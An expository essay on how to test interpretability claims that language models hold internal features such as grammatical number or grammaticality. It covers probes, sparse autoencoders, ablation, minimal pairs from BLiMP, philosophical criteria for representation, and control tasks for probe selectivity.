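# How to test whether language models possess claimed internal features

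## What it means to say a language model has an internal feature

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text. Its developers choose the training procedure but mostly have to find out afterwards what the network has learned. One way is to examine the numbers inside the network. This research, called interpretability, very often leads to a claim that the model contains some *feature*: a property of the input, such as a subject being plural, that some part of the model's internal state represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces such claims from the mid-2010s, when researchers inspected neurons one by one and reported some that tracked quotation marks or brackets, to the tools that by 2024 could extract features from models with a billion parameters or more. It also records a growing demand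 within the field that the claims be falsifiable.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) tests a version of the claim that a language model contains a unit that detects ungrammatical sentences. In this version, the unit becomes active when the model processes a grammatical violation, and its activity lowers the probability of the sentence. The claim would be false if the unit were just as active on well-formed sentences, or if it responded to rare words that happened to be more common in the ungrammatical test sentences. It would also be false if switching the unit off changed nothing, or if it made all sentences more probable, whether grammatical or not, since the unit would then be related to fluency in general rather than to grammar specifically. To check for these results, a researcher needs a way to locate the unit, a way to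 switch it off, and sentences that differ in grammaticality and as little else as possible.

### From text to log-likelihood

The text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in sequence, with each layer adding to the output of the earlier ones. The vector at a given layer and token is called an *activation*. The most common type of language model learns by predicting the next word (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). In this type of model, the activation at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

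To score a whole sentence, researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, each in the context of the tokens before it:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A sentence's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. If a sentence's three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, its log-likelihood is −0.69 − 2.30 − 3.91, or about −6.9 nats. A sentence whose log-likelihood is one nat higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. When researchers write that a model "prefers" a sentence, they mean only that the sentence has a higher log-likelihood.

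### Features, directions and the tools for finding them

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts, so anything that counts as a feature is interpretable by definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines features purely geometrically and treats whether a given feature means anything as an empirical question. The second definition is better for testing because a claim that is true by definition cannot fail a test.

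The basic object is usually a *direction*, a vector with as many entries as the activation. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products measures how far the activation extends along the direction. If the result is high when a sentence's subject is plural and low when it is singular, the direction is a candidate for a feature representing grammatical number. Researchers look at directions because single neurons (the individual entries of an activation) are often hard to label. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires both for plural nouns and for comments in Python code. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

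Besides the feature itself, a *mechanism* includes the steps that compute the property from the input and the steps that use it to produce the output. Researchers differ over how to describe these steps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists accounts based on single neurons, feature directions, circuits of interacting components and trajectories through a state space. A unit that responds to errors would be at most one part of a mechanism for handling them.

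Two of the main tools locate candidates. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. In one very plain version they average the activations of grammatical sentences, average those of ungrammatical ones, and use the difference between the averages as a direction. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a weighted sum of directions,

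$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the directions $d_i$ come from a large learned set, and only a few of the weights $f_i$ differ from zero at any one time. Nobody tells the SAE what its units should stand for. People attach the labels afterwards, and each label is a hypothesis.

The other two tools change the model's internal state to see what follows. *Ablation* removes a candidate feature, usually by setting its weight to zero, and researchers compare the output with and without it. A *counterfactual intervention* gives the feature a different value instead. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, do this by running the model on a base sentence $b$ and a source sentence $s$, and replacing the base activation $f(b)$ with

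$$f(b) + \big(f(s)\cdot a - f(b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

We can test a direction $a$ of length one by replacing the activation's value along $a$ with the value from a source sentence, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If $a$ encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and the source has a plural subject, the model should continue a singular sentence with a plural verb.

### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

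All four tools need sentences that differ in one known respect. Arora and colleagues take an example from an older test collection, SyntaxGym (the asterisk is the linguist's mark for an ungrammatical sentence):

- The author near the senators is good.
- \*The author near the senators are good.

This is a *minimal pair*, two sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. The noun "senators" is a distractor, also known as an attractor. The verb has to agree with "author", but a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would prefer the wrong sentence. Without the distractor, the shortcut and the rule would give the same answer. The mirror-image pair, "The authors near the senator are/\*is good", matters too, because a model that always gave "is" a higher probability than "are" would pass the first pair. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural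 Language Models* (2020) therefore counts a success only when the model gets both the singular and the plural version right. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) includes all four combinations of singular and plural nouns, partly to catch models that rely on a rule of thumb such as "several nouns, so probably a plural verb".

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) found in *BLiMP* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 22 percentage points lower on subject-verb agreement when a distractor noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Because such errors are uneven, *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that models may rely on more specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general agreement rule.

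The same material can be paired differently. Arora and colleagues keep only the grammatical sentences and contrast "The author near the senators is" with "The authors near the senators are". The number of the subject changes, but both sentences are grammatical. A search for a number feature needs this contrast rather than the first, which is the one needed to find an error detector.

For errors, the standard English collection is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, BLiMP, which Warstadt and colleagues built by filling linguists' sentence templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. It has 67 datasets of 1,000 pairs each. The original paper sorts them into 12 phenomena. Hardy and Padó count 13, because they list separately the restrictions that verbs place on the meaning of their nouns (a picture cannot respect anyone). Four of the phenomena recur in feature studies:

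| Phenomenon | The rule | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The verb matches its subject in number | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | \*These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Negative polarity items | Words like "ever" need a suitable context, such as a negation | The truck has clearly tipped over. | \*The truck has ever tipped over. |
| Filler-gap dependencies | A word like "what" goes with an empty position later on | Brett knew what many waiters find. | \*Brett knew that many waiters find. |
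| Islands | A question word cannot leave certain phrases | Which bikes is John fixing? | \*Which is John fixing bikes? |

Warstadt and colleagues asked English speakers to choose the better of two sentences. Individuals agreed with the benchmark 88.6% of the time, and majority votes agreed with it 96.4% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall, with nearly perfect scores on the agreement of words like "themselves" and 70.6% on syntactic islands.

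*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues concede that sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers" turn up, but answer that both members of a pair are then equally implausible. This answer deals with the implausibility but does less about the lack of variety, which matters when looking for features because a unit that responds to a quirk of one template can look very much like a unit that responds to grammar.

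### Grammaticality, probability and acceptability

Minimal pairs are necessary because grammaticality, probability and acceptability are distinct, though they tend to go together. *Grammaticality* is whether a sentence follows the rules of the language. *Probability* is what the model computes. *Acceptability* is how good a sentence sounds to speakers. Researchers measure it with ratings, and it depends on plausibility and other factors as well as grammar.

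Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although it makes no sense and was highly improbable when he coined it. Probability can also rank an ungrammatical sentence above a grammatical one. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) reports that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵, because its words are rarer. Acceptability also differs from grammaticality. A phrase like "the key to the cabinets are" breaks the agreement rule, yet people often produce such errors, and *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) cites reading-time evidence that they notice the wrong verb less when a distractor such as "cabinets" precedes it.

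Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain how probability can still carry information about grammar. In their account someone who produces a sentence $s$ starts from a message $m$ and expresses it either grammatically ($g=1$) or with an error ($g=0$), so that

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

An ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is more probable. "\*He went to the store herself" may well be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", since people talk about some man far more often than about a Cordelia. In a true minimal pair, the bad sentence is one error away from the good one and expresses the same message. If the message has probability $P(m)$, errors have a small probability $\varepsilon$, and there are $K$ possible errors, then the good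 sentence has a probability of about $P(m)(1-\varepsilon)$. The bad one has a probability of about $P(m)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/K$, ignoring other messages that might have led to it. $P(m)$ cancels in the ratio, so the log probabilities differ by about $\log(K/\varepsilon)$, which depends only on the error.

The account also correctly predicts that comparison will fail without the pairing. The models that Hu and colleagues tested chose the right member of a pair about 80% of the time. When they pooled the sentences and tried to separate good from bad by probability, either raw or corrected for length and word frequency, the separation never exceeded 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Critics such as Leivada and colleagues had taken the lack of a dividing threshold as a sign that models do not capture grammaticality. Hu and colleagues reply that messages vary so much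 in probability that no threshold should be expected even from a model that has learned the grammar well, which seems right. A unit that only tracks how improbable the text is will also separate many minimal pairs, so success on those pairs can be mistaken for support for the detector claim.

### Why a preference does not require a detector

A language model can reliably prefer "The author near the senators is good" to "The author near the senators are good" without representing the second sentence as wrong. The two sentences are identical up to the verb, so the model's activations are too, and the model computes the probability of "are" before "are" enters it as input. A unit that becomes active at the wrong verb can therefore change only the probabilities of the words that follow. In BLiMP's pair "Many girls insulted themselves/\*herself", only the full stop follows the pronoun. To get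 such pairs right, a model needs only to keep track of the subject's number and make matching words more probable.

A model could also have an error detector. If errors cluster in the training text, detecting one would help the model predict the next one. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, raise this possibility for grammaticality but do not test it.

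A model can also prefer the correct sentence for the wrong reason. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a model may favour "The cats are numerous" because "are numerous" is far more common than "is numerous", regardless of what it computed about the cats. In their filler-gap tests, GPT-2 chose sentences like "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad" over versions with "who" 97% of the time. In the reverse case, where "Nina has learned who most men sound like" is right and "that" is wrong, it scored 56%, close to guessing. A model that counts only five-word sequences scored 83% and 18% on the same two tests. A simple bias towards "that" would produce this pattern without any knowledge of filler-gap dependencies or any detector of their violation.

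Evidence from inside the model narrows the options but doesn't settle the question. Li and Kim fitted probes in 25 models to a mixture of sentences from the linguistics literature, then tested the probes on BLiMP. A single direction separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 13.4% of the 67 datasets for the smallest model and in 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, one of the largest. So the larger models carry information about grammaticality in a form that generalises well beyond one rule. But Li and Kim add that the mechanism that places a sentence on one side or the other remains unknown. One dedicated unit might do it, or many separate processes, such as one for agreement and another for islands, might each push the activation slightly in the same direction. A probe would work equally well in either case.

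## Turning a claim about a feature into predictions that can fail

"The model has a feature for grammatical number" can mean several things, and evidence for the weakest claim does little to support the strongest. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up Leavitt and Morcos's earlier criticism that parts of the interpretability literature build intuitions instead of stating falsifiable hypotheses. It rates causal and mechanistic work somewhat better, as weakly to moderately falsifiable, but finds that many current interpretations still fall short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of valid mechanistic interpretability, so an explanation that yields no testable predictions does not qualify.

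### Five claims of increasing strength

Suppose a researcher has found a direction along which activations extend further when the subject is plural. At least five claims could follow.

| Claim | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject's number is decodable | A probe reads it correctly from new sentences | The probe only guesses, or follows a cue such as a final "-s" |
| The model uses the feature | Changing its value from plural to singular makes "is" more probable relative to "are" | The balance between the two verbs stays the same |
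| The feature affects number and little else | The same change leaves tense, word meaning and sentence structure alone | Other predictions shift as much as agreement does |
| It works across constructions | A direction found with "The author near the senators" also controls the verb after "The author that the senators like" | It controls the verb only in the construction that supplied it |
| One feature serves all cases | Removing it ruins agreement everywhere, and no separate feature does the same job | Agreement survives in some sentences, or a second feature also controls it |

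The claims are ordered by how much they assert, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. A feature might control the verb in every construction and still disturb the tense.

Even the claim that grammatical number is decodable can fail only if the test nouns are chosen carefully. Most English plurals end in "-s", so a probe that had learned only to detect the ending would do well on most sentences. The researcher has to include nouns whose ending doesn't match their number, such as the plural "children" and the singular "boss".

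A test of whether a model uses a feature should predict the direction in which editing the feature will change the output. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of editing the representation of "People" from plural to singular, which should shift the model's prediction for the next word from "are" towards "is". An edit that made both verbs less probable would show only that it had damaged something.

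A result in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) shows how a claim of narrow effect can fail. In Pythia 1B, three attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, appeared to serve filler-gap dependencies. Amplifying their activations raised BLiMP scores on filler-gap sentences, except where the scores were already at the maximum and stayed there. It also raised some scores for subject-verb agreement, but only on sentences where a prepositional phrase or relative clause with a distractor noun separated the subject from the verb. So the heads do not serve only filler-gap dependencies. They may help connect words across intervening material in general, but testing this new claim requires evidence other than the result that suggested it.

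The claim that one feature serves all cases is the hardest to support because it requires that nothing else in the model plays the same role. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can meet strict causal criteria. Each predicted the behaviour and matched the network's internal states, yet they proposed different algorithms or located the same algorithm in different parts of the activation space. The paper also considers the pragmatic view that this need not matter if an explanation is good enough for prediction and control. That seems fair if a researcher only wants to change the verb, but less so if they want to know how the model computes agreement or need a guarantee that deleting the feature deletes the ability.

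### How claims outrun their evidence

Interpretability papers often slip from one of these claims to a stronger one. Joshi and colleagues list the usual slips: from decodability to use, from the tested prompts to all prompts, from a component that can produce a behaviour to one the behaviour needs, and from "a circuit" to "the circuit". They sort the claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs:

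- *Association*: do the activations differ between singular and plural subjects?
- *Intervention*: does changing the activations change the verb, on average, over a set of sentences?
- *Counterfactual*: in this particular sentence, where the model preferred "are", would it have preferred "is" if the feature had been singular?

Evidence on one rung of the causal ladder does not justify a claim on the next rung up. A probe shows only associations. Ablation usually provides evidence on the middle rung, intervention, and so do counterfactual interventions, despite their name. Joshi and colleagues hold that the top rung, counterfactuals, also requires a structural model stating what stays fixed when the feature changes. This requirement seems too strict for a language model, since anyone can rerun the model on the same sentence with one value changed. But a rerun does not show what would happen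 on other sentences, and it cannot rule out that another component would have produced the same effect.

To see how common the problem is, they compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They put words such as "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" on the top rung. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. For 12.4%, the gap was two rungs, as when a paper describes a successful probe by saying that the model "encodes" the property. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

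The figure needs several qualifications, most of which Joshi and colleagues supply. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the first annotations. When seven language models then classified the same claims, their agreement on the size of the gap was only 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If phrases like "the circuit" count as naming conventions, the share falls to 47.0%. The study also measured how a reader could interpret a sentence rather than what its writer meant, and many researchers use "encodes" as shorthand for "is decodable from". Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable. It is better evidence of loose vocabulary, which still matters for testing because readers need to know which claim a paper makes before they can tell what would refute it.

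### Harding's three criteria for representation

"Represents" is one of the words in need of a firmer meaning. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes one that experiments can test. She divides a model in two at some chosen point. The *upstream system* turns an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and the *downstream system* turns that activation into the output. For a task $D$, which supplies the inputs, $h(D)$ is the whole pattern of activations. Harding then gives three criteria for saying that the activations represent a property $Z$, such as number:

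- *Information*: $h(D)$ carries information about $Z$.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for $h(s)$ to get $Z$ wrong for some input.

The information criterion has a standard measure, the mutual information between the property and the activation:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can never be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so the activation carries at least $H(Z)$ minus that loss in information about the property. If half the subjects are plural, $H(Z)$ is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about grammatical number.

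The criterion of use requires an intervention that makes the activation less informative about $Z$ and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model was using the information, its output should then get worse. But nobody knows how the downstream system reads the activation, so Harding uses probes to stand in for the ways it might. A proper intervention makes every plausible, successful probe for $Z$ less certain while barely changing the predictions of probes for other properties.

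She illustrates the second requirement with number agreement. Given "The man with the children [MASK] at us", BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words, correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher suspects that BERT relies on whether the nouns are singular or plural, removes that information, and predicts that the two verb forms will become about equally probable. The prediction comes true. But if the edit also scrambled the model's information about which words depend on which, the researcher still doesn't know whether BERT was using grammatical number. Probes for sentence structure, applied before and after the edit, would have revealed the problem.

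The third criterion is about errors. Suppose BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that some component misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes". Harding's test is to change the activation so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the explanation is right, BERT should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, and if it doesn't, the explanation fails for that component. The same test works for number. A researcher can collect sentences in which the model wrongly gives "are" a higher probability than "is", such as after "The author near the senators", then set the candidate feature to singular and see whether probability shifts towards "is". If the direction merely correlates with number, there is no particular reason to expect that changing it will repair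 these errors.

Harding presents her criteria as building blocks for a notion of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. She also accepts that no experiment can try every possible probe or control for every other property, so she treats representation as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on what the researcher wants to explain. That is sensible, but it weakens the test unless the researcher sets the threshold in advance, because someone who decides afterwards how much worse the output had to get can rescue almost any claim.

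### The dispute over error and tasks

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with much of this but drops the misrepresentation criterion. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disturb it. Yetman holds that these conditions are jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

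The objection to Harding is that whether a system represents something correctly does not by itself explain whether it succeeds. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost as reliably as someone who holds it the right way will arrive. And a map that is wrong about everything except the highways will still serve a driver who stays on them.

The highway map is a problem for Harding's test, which counts an activation as misrepresenting a property only if correcting it improves the output. Correcting the side streets would not help this driver, so the test would find no error in a map that is mostly wrong. The objection is weaker against the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible. It also matters less for grammatical number, where a wrong value should usually lead to a wrong verb. A successful repair is good evidence for a feature, but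 a failed one could mean that the model does not rely on that value for the task.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. Having a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, a feature for grammatical number should affect the choice between "themselves" and "itself" as well as between "are" and "is". If it controlled only the verb, Harding could still say that the model represents number for verb agreement, but Yetman wants an account that covers number-related behaviour more generally. Yetman grants that tying representation to a task is not a serious fault given Harding's practical aims. An experiment can easily combine the two positions, because each task supplies a separate prediction, and the general claim gains support as more of those predictions hold up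 when tested.

### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a more ambitious kind of feature, an internal representation of truth that would justify saying that a model has beliefs. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees. *Accuracy* means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on topics where the model should know the answer. *Coherence* means that they are logically consistent and survive rephrasing. *Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subject areas. *Use* means that the beliefs help determine the output.

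Herrmann and Levinstein have evidence that accuracy alone is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. So the probes were not detecting truth in general. Coherence alone is not enough either. Burns and colleagues searched for a representation that gave consistent answers to a statement and its negation, but Herrmann and Levinstein found the method fragile. They think this is because too many other properties are also coherent, including "most Westerners believe this".

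The accuracy and use standards correspond to Harding's information and use criteria. They consider her misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, since a representation of truth can misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value. They write that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties in general, but this seems doubtful for grammatical number. Uniformity is very close to the claim that a feature works across constructions, and a direction that meant "plural" in one construction and "singular" in another would fail both. Coherence also has a modest counterpart. "The author and the senator" takes a plural verb although both nouns are singular, so a feature for the subject's number should register the whole phrase as plural.

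Grammatical number and belief differ mainly in how easily one can test whether a model uses them. A model that uses the number of a plural subject should produce "are" rather than "is". It is harder to predict the output from a belief, because a model could use the same true belief to inform or to deceive. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that testing whether a model uses its beliefs requires a fuller understanding of what the model is doing.

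### Whether internal tests need behavioural grounding

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internal methods are enough to show that a model has a mental state. They object to finding a candidate state inside the model, checking it against a list of functions that beliefs, desires or intentions should have, and attributing the mental state if the list fits. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial, and act on it throughout, without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides behaviour, occurs across many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so a candidate could pass the tests for belief without being one. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the circumstances, because belief responds to evidence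 while acceptance shifts with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are much too coarse to detect this difference.

They borrow a parallel from neuroscience. Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. A more detailed example is weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realised that these broad signals were mostly for communication and that prey produced narrow ones. This led them to test narrow signals, which revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

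Defenders of internal tests can reply that the argument is aimed at beliefs, desires and intentions, and that grammatical features are much easier to test. Claims about number already start from behaviour, the model's choice of verb in minimal pairs, and researchers know a good deal about when that choice goes wrong. People who study internals can also use the remedy that Friedman and Duede propose, which is to vary the context until the rival explanations predict different results. The negation experiment did this with a probe.

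Behavioural tests also can't distinguish between two models that choose the same verbs in every test, one by tracking grammatical number and the other by using a large collection of word patterns. A claim about a feature concerns that difference. Herrmann and Levinstein add that behavioural evidence about language models is limited, while access to their internals is complete. The claim about behavioural evidence has become dated since 2024 because, as Friedman and Duede point out, models now use tools and act in richer settings. Access to internals is still complete, but being able to read and change every value in a model doesn't mean we understand those values.

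Friedman and Duede concede that internal methods may produce important results, though not the largest part of the explanation. Their most useful idea for grammatical features is the *severe test*, which comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. They apply the idea to behaviour, but it suits probes and interventions just as well. A probe for grammatical number that has only been given plurals ending in "-s" has not faced a severe test, however high its accuracy.

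### What a failed prediction refutes

So far it has seemed that a failed prediction sinks the claim behind it. It rarely does so directly. A hypothesis $H$ about a feature predicts a result $P$ only with the help of auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ about the probe, the intervention and the sentences:

$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow P$$

If $P$ fails to occur, at least one of the statements on the left is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. *Putnam's Critical and Explanatory Tendencies Interpreted from a Machine Learning Perspective* (2025) discusses Hilary Putnam's related point that scientists usually question and revise the auxiliary statements before they give up the theory.

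A researcher might test the hypothesis that a model uses a certain direction to choose between "is" and "are" by setting the activation's value along that direction to zero, and find that agreement stays as good as before. The hypothesis may be wrong, but there are other possible explanations. The edit may have left the same information elsewhere in the activation, in a form that the model could read but the researcher's probe could not. A back-up mechanism in a later layer may have compensated. The model may already have copied the subject's number to another token, which the edit did not affect. The test sentences may also have been so simple that a common word sequence was enough to get the verb right.

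A successful prediction also depends on such assumptions. If agreement collapses after the edit, that may be because the edit pushed the activation far outside its normal range and disrupted the model's behavior in general.

Researchers can test many of the auxiliary assumptions separately, using methods Harding suggests. They can check that an edit has removed the information by training several different probes for number, not just the one that guided the edit. They can check that the effect is specific by comparing the edit with random edits that move the activation equally far. They can look for compensation in later layers by decoding the model's provisional prediction after each one and seeing where the effect disappears. If new probes can still easily decode number after the edit, the experiment has not yet tested the hypothesis. If none of them can, the random edits have the expected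 effect and the model still gets agreement right, the results are strong evidence against the hypothesis.

If removing the feature doesn't harm agreement, a researcher can still defend the claim by suggesting that an undiscovered back-up mechanism compensated. This may be true, since networks do sometimes compensate for damage. But the researcher is then also predicting that agreement will suffer once both the feature and its back-up are removed. Unless someone looks for the back-up, no result of the original experiment could have counted against the claim.

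## Testing whether the property can be read from the model's activations

The weakest claim a researcher can make about a feature is that it can be decoded from the model's activations. Testing this requires labelled sentences and a probe. Probes often reach very high accuracy, but the accuracy is hard to interpret because a probe can succeed even when the model has not performed the computation that the researcher attributes to it.

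### How researchers train a probe

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, built a probe for grammaticality, and their procedure is typical. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books, then damaged a copy of each by inserting up to five random tokens, deleting up to five, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his , Nelly?" They ran every sentence through a language model and recorded the activation $h$ at the final token, where a model that works from left to right has the whole sentence behind it. The probe turns this activation into a probability that the sentence is undamaged:

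$$p(\text{grammatical} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probe gives the correct labels a high probability, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The language model doesn't change. Wang and colleagues held out a fifth of the sentences to choose the layer and the penalty's size.

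They then tested the probe on BLiMP and two other collections whose errors do not resemble random shuffles. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did, and its scores correlated only modestly with those probabilities (0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, across six models). On pairs where both sentences are grammatical but one is implausible, the probabilities did better than the probe. This is roughly how a probe for grammar should behave. These results are also much better evidence than a high score on additional damaged sentences would have been, since a probe can recognise "What his , Nelly?" as ungrammatical without any information about agreement or islands.

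This probe is linear, so it only measures how far an activation extends along one direction. Many researchers have instead used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can combine the entries of an activation in more complicated ways. They usually do so because a model might store a property in a form that no single direction captures. However, a more powerful probe can also compute more of the property itself, rather than reading it from the activation.

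### What a high accuracy can hide

Suppose a probe must classify nouns as singular or plural, and the activation at "senators" encodes only which word it is. A powerful enough probe can still succeed by memorising which words are singular and which are plural, so the information about number comes from the probe, not the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input.

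Even a weak probe can mislead by detecting a property that happens to accompany the claimed one. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3-14B's activations to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning questions. The probes reached 100% accuracy at layer 32. But the researchers had deliberately followed the common practice of taking each type of question from a different benchmark, so a probe for the benchmark divided the questions the same way and also scored 100%. They then removed from the activations whatever a linear regression could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

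This test cannot establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that the separation is entirely an artefact of format. Benchmark and reasoning type coincide perfectly in their data, so subtracting the effect of benchmark also removes any effect of reasoning type. The probe would therefore have dropped to chance even if Qwen did represent types of reasoning. The experiment does show that the probe's original 100% accuracy was not evidence of such a representation. No later correction could have separated the two explanations, because the data contained no deductive question from an inductive benchmark. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because both members of a pair come from the same template.

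### Control tasks and probe selectivity

To find out how much a probe can learn by memorising words, Hewitt and Liang gave it a task that only memorising could solve. Their main case was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the *control task* they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. No fact about grammar predicts these tags. The probe has to identify the word and look up its tag. Probe selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

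$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with these results in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and could reproduce nearly all the random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is very weak evidence about ELMo. Making the MLP much smaller barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

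The MLP probe also frequently labelled words in company names as plural because they ended in "-s", as in "Environmental Systems Co.", while the linear probe did this much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP had enough capacity to detect plural-looking words and proper names separately and then combine the two. If so, the MLP reflected what ELMo had computed less faithfully than the linear probe did, even though it was more accurate. A probe for grammatical number could similarly mislabel "boss" as plural.

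Selectivity can also change which layer appears to represent a property better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier studies had taken such gaps to mean that the first layer represented parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Words are probably easier to identify from the first layer, which would help the probe predict a word's part of speech from its identity. A probe on an untrained network built on the same word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of only 20.6, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes a trained layer from one that has learned nothing about context.

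High selectivity seems to be weaker evidence that the activations genuinely encode the property than Barez and colleagues suggest. The control task checks only whether the probe is memorising words, and a probe can use a different shortcut. For example, a probe for grammatical number that only detected a final "-s" would do well on real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high.

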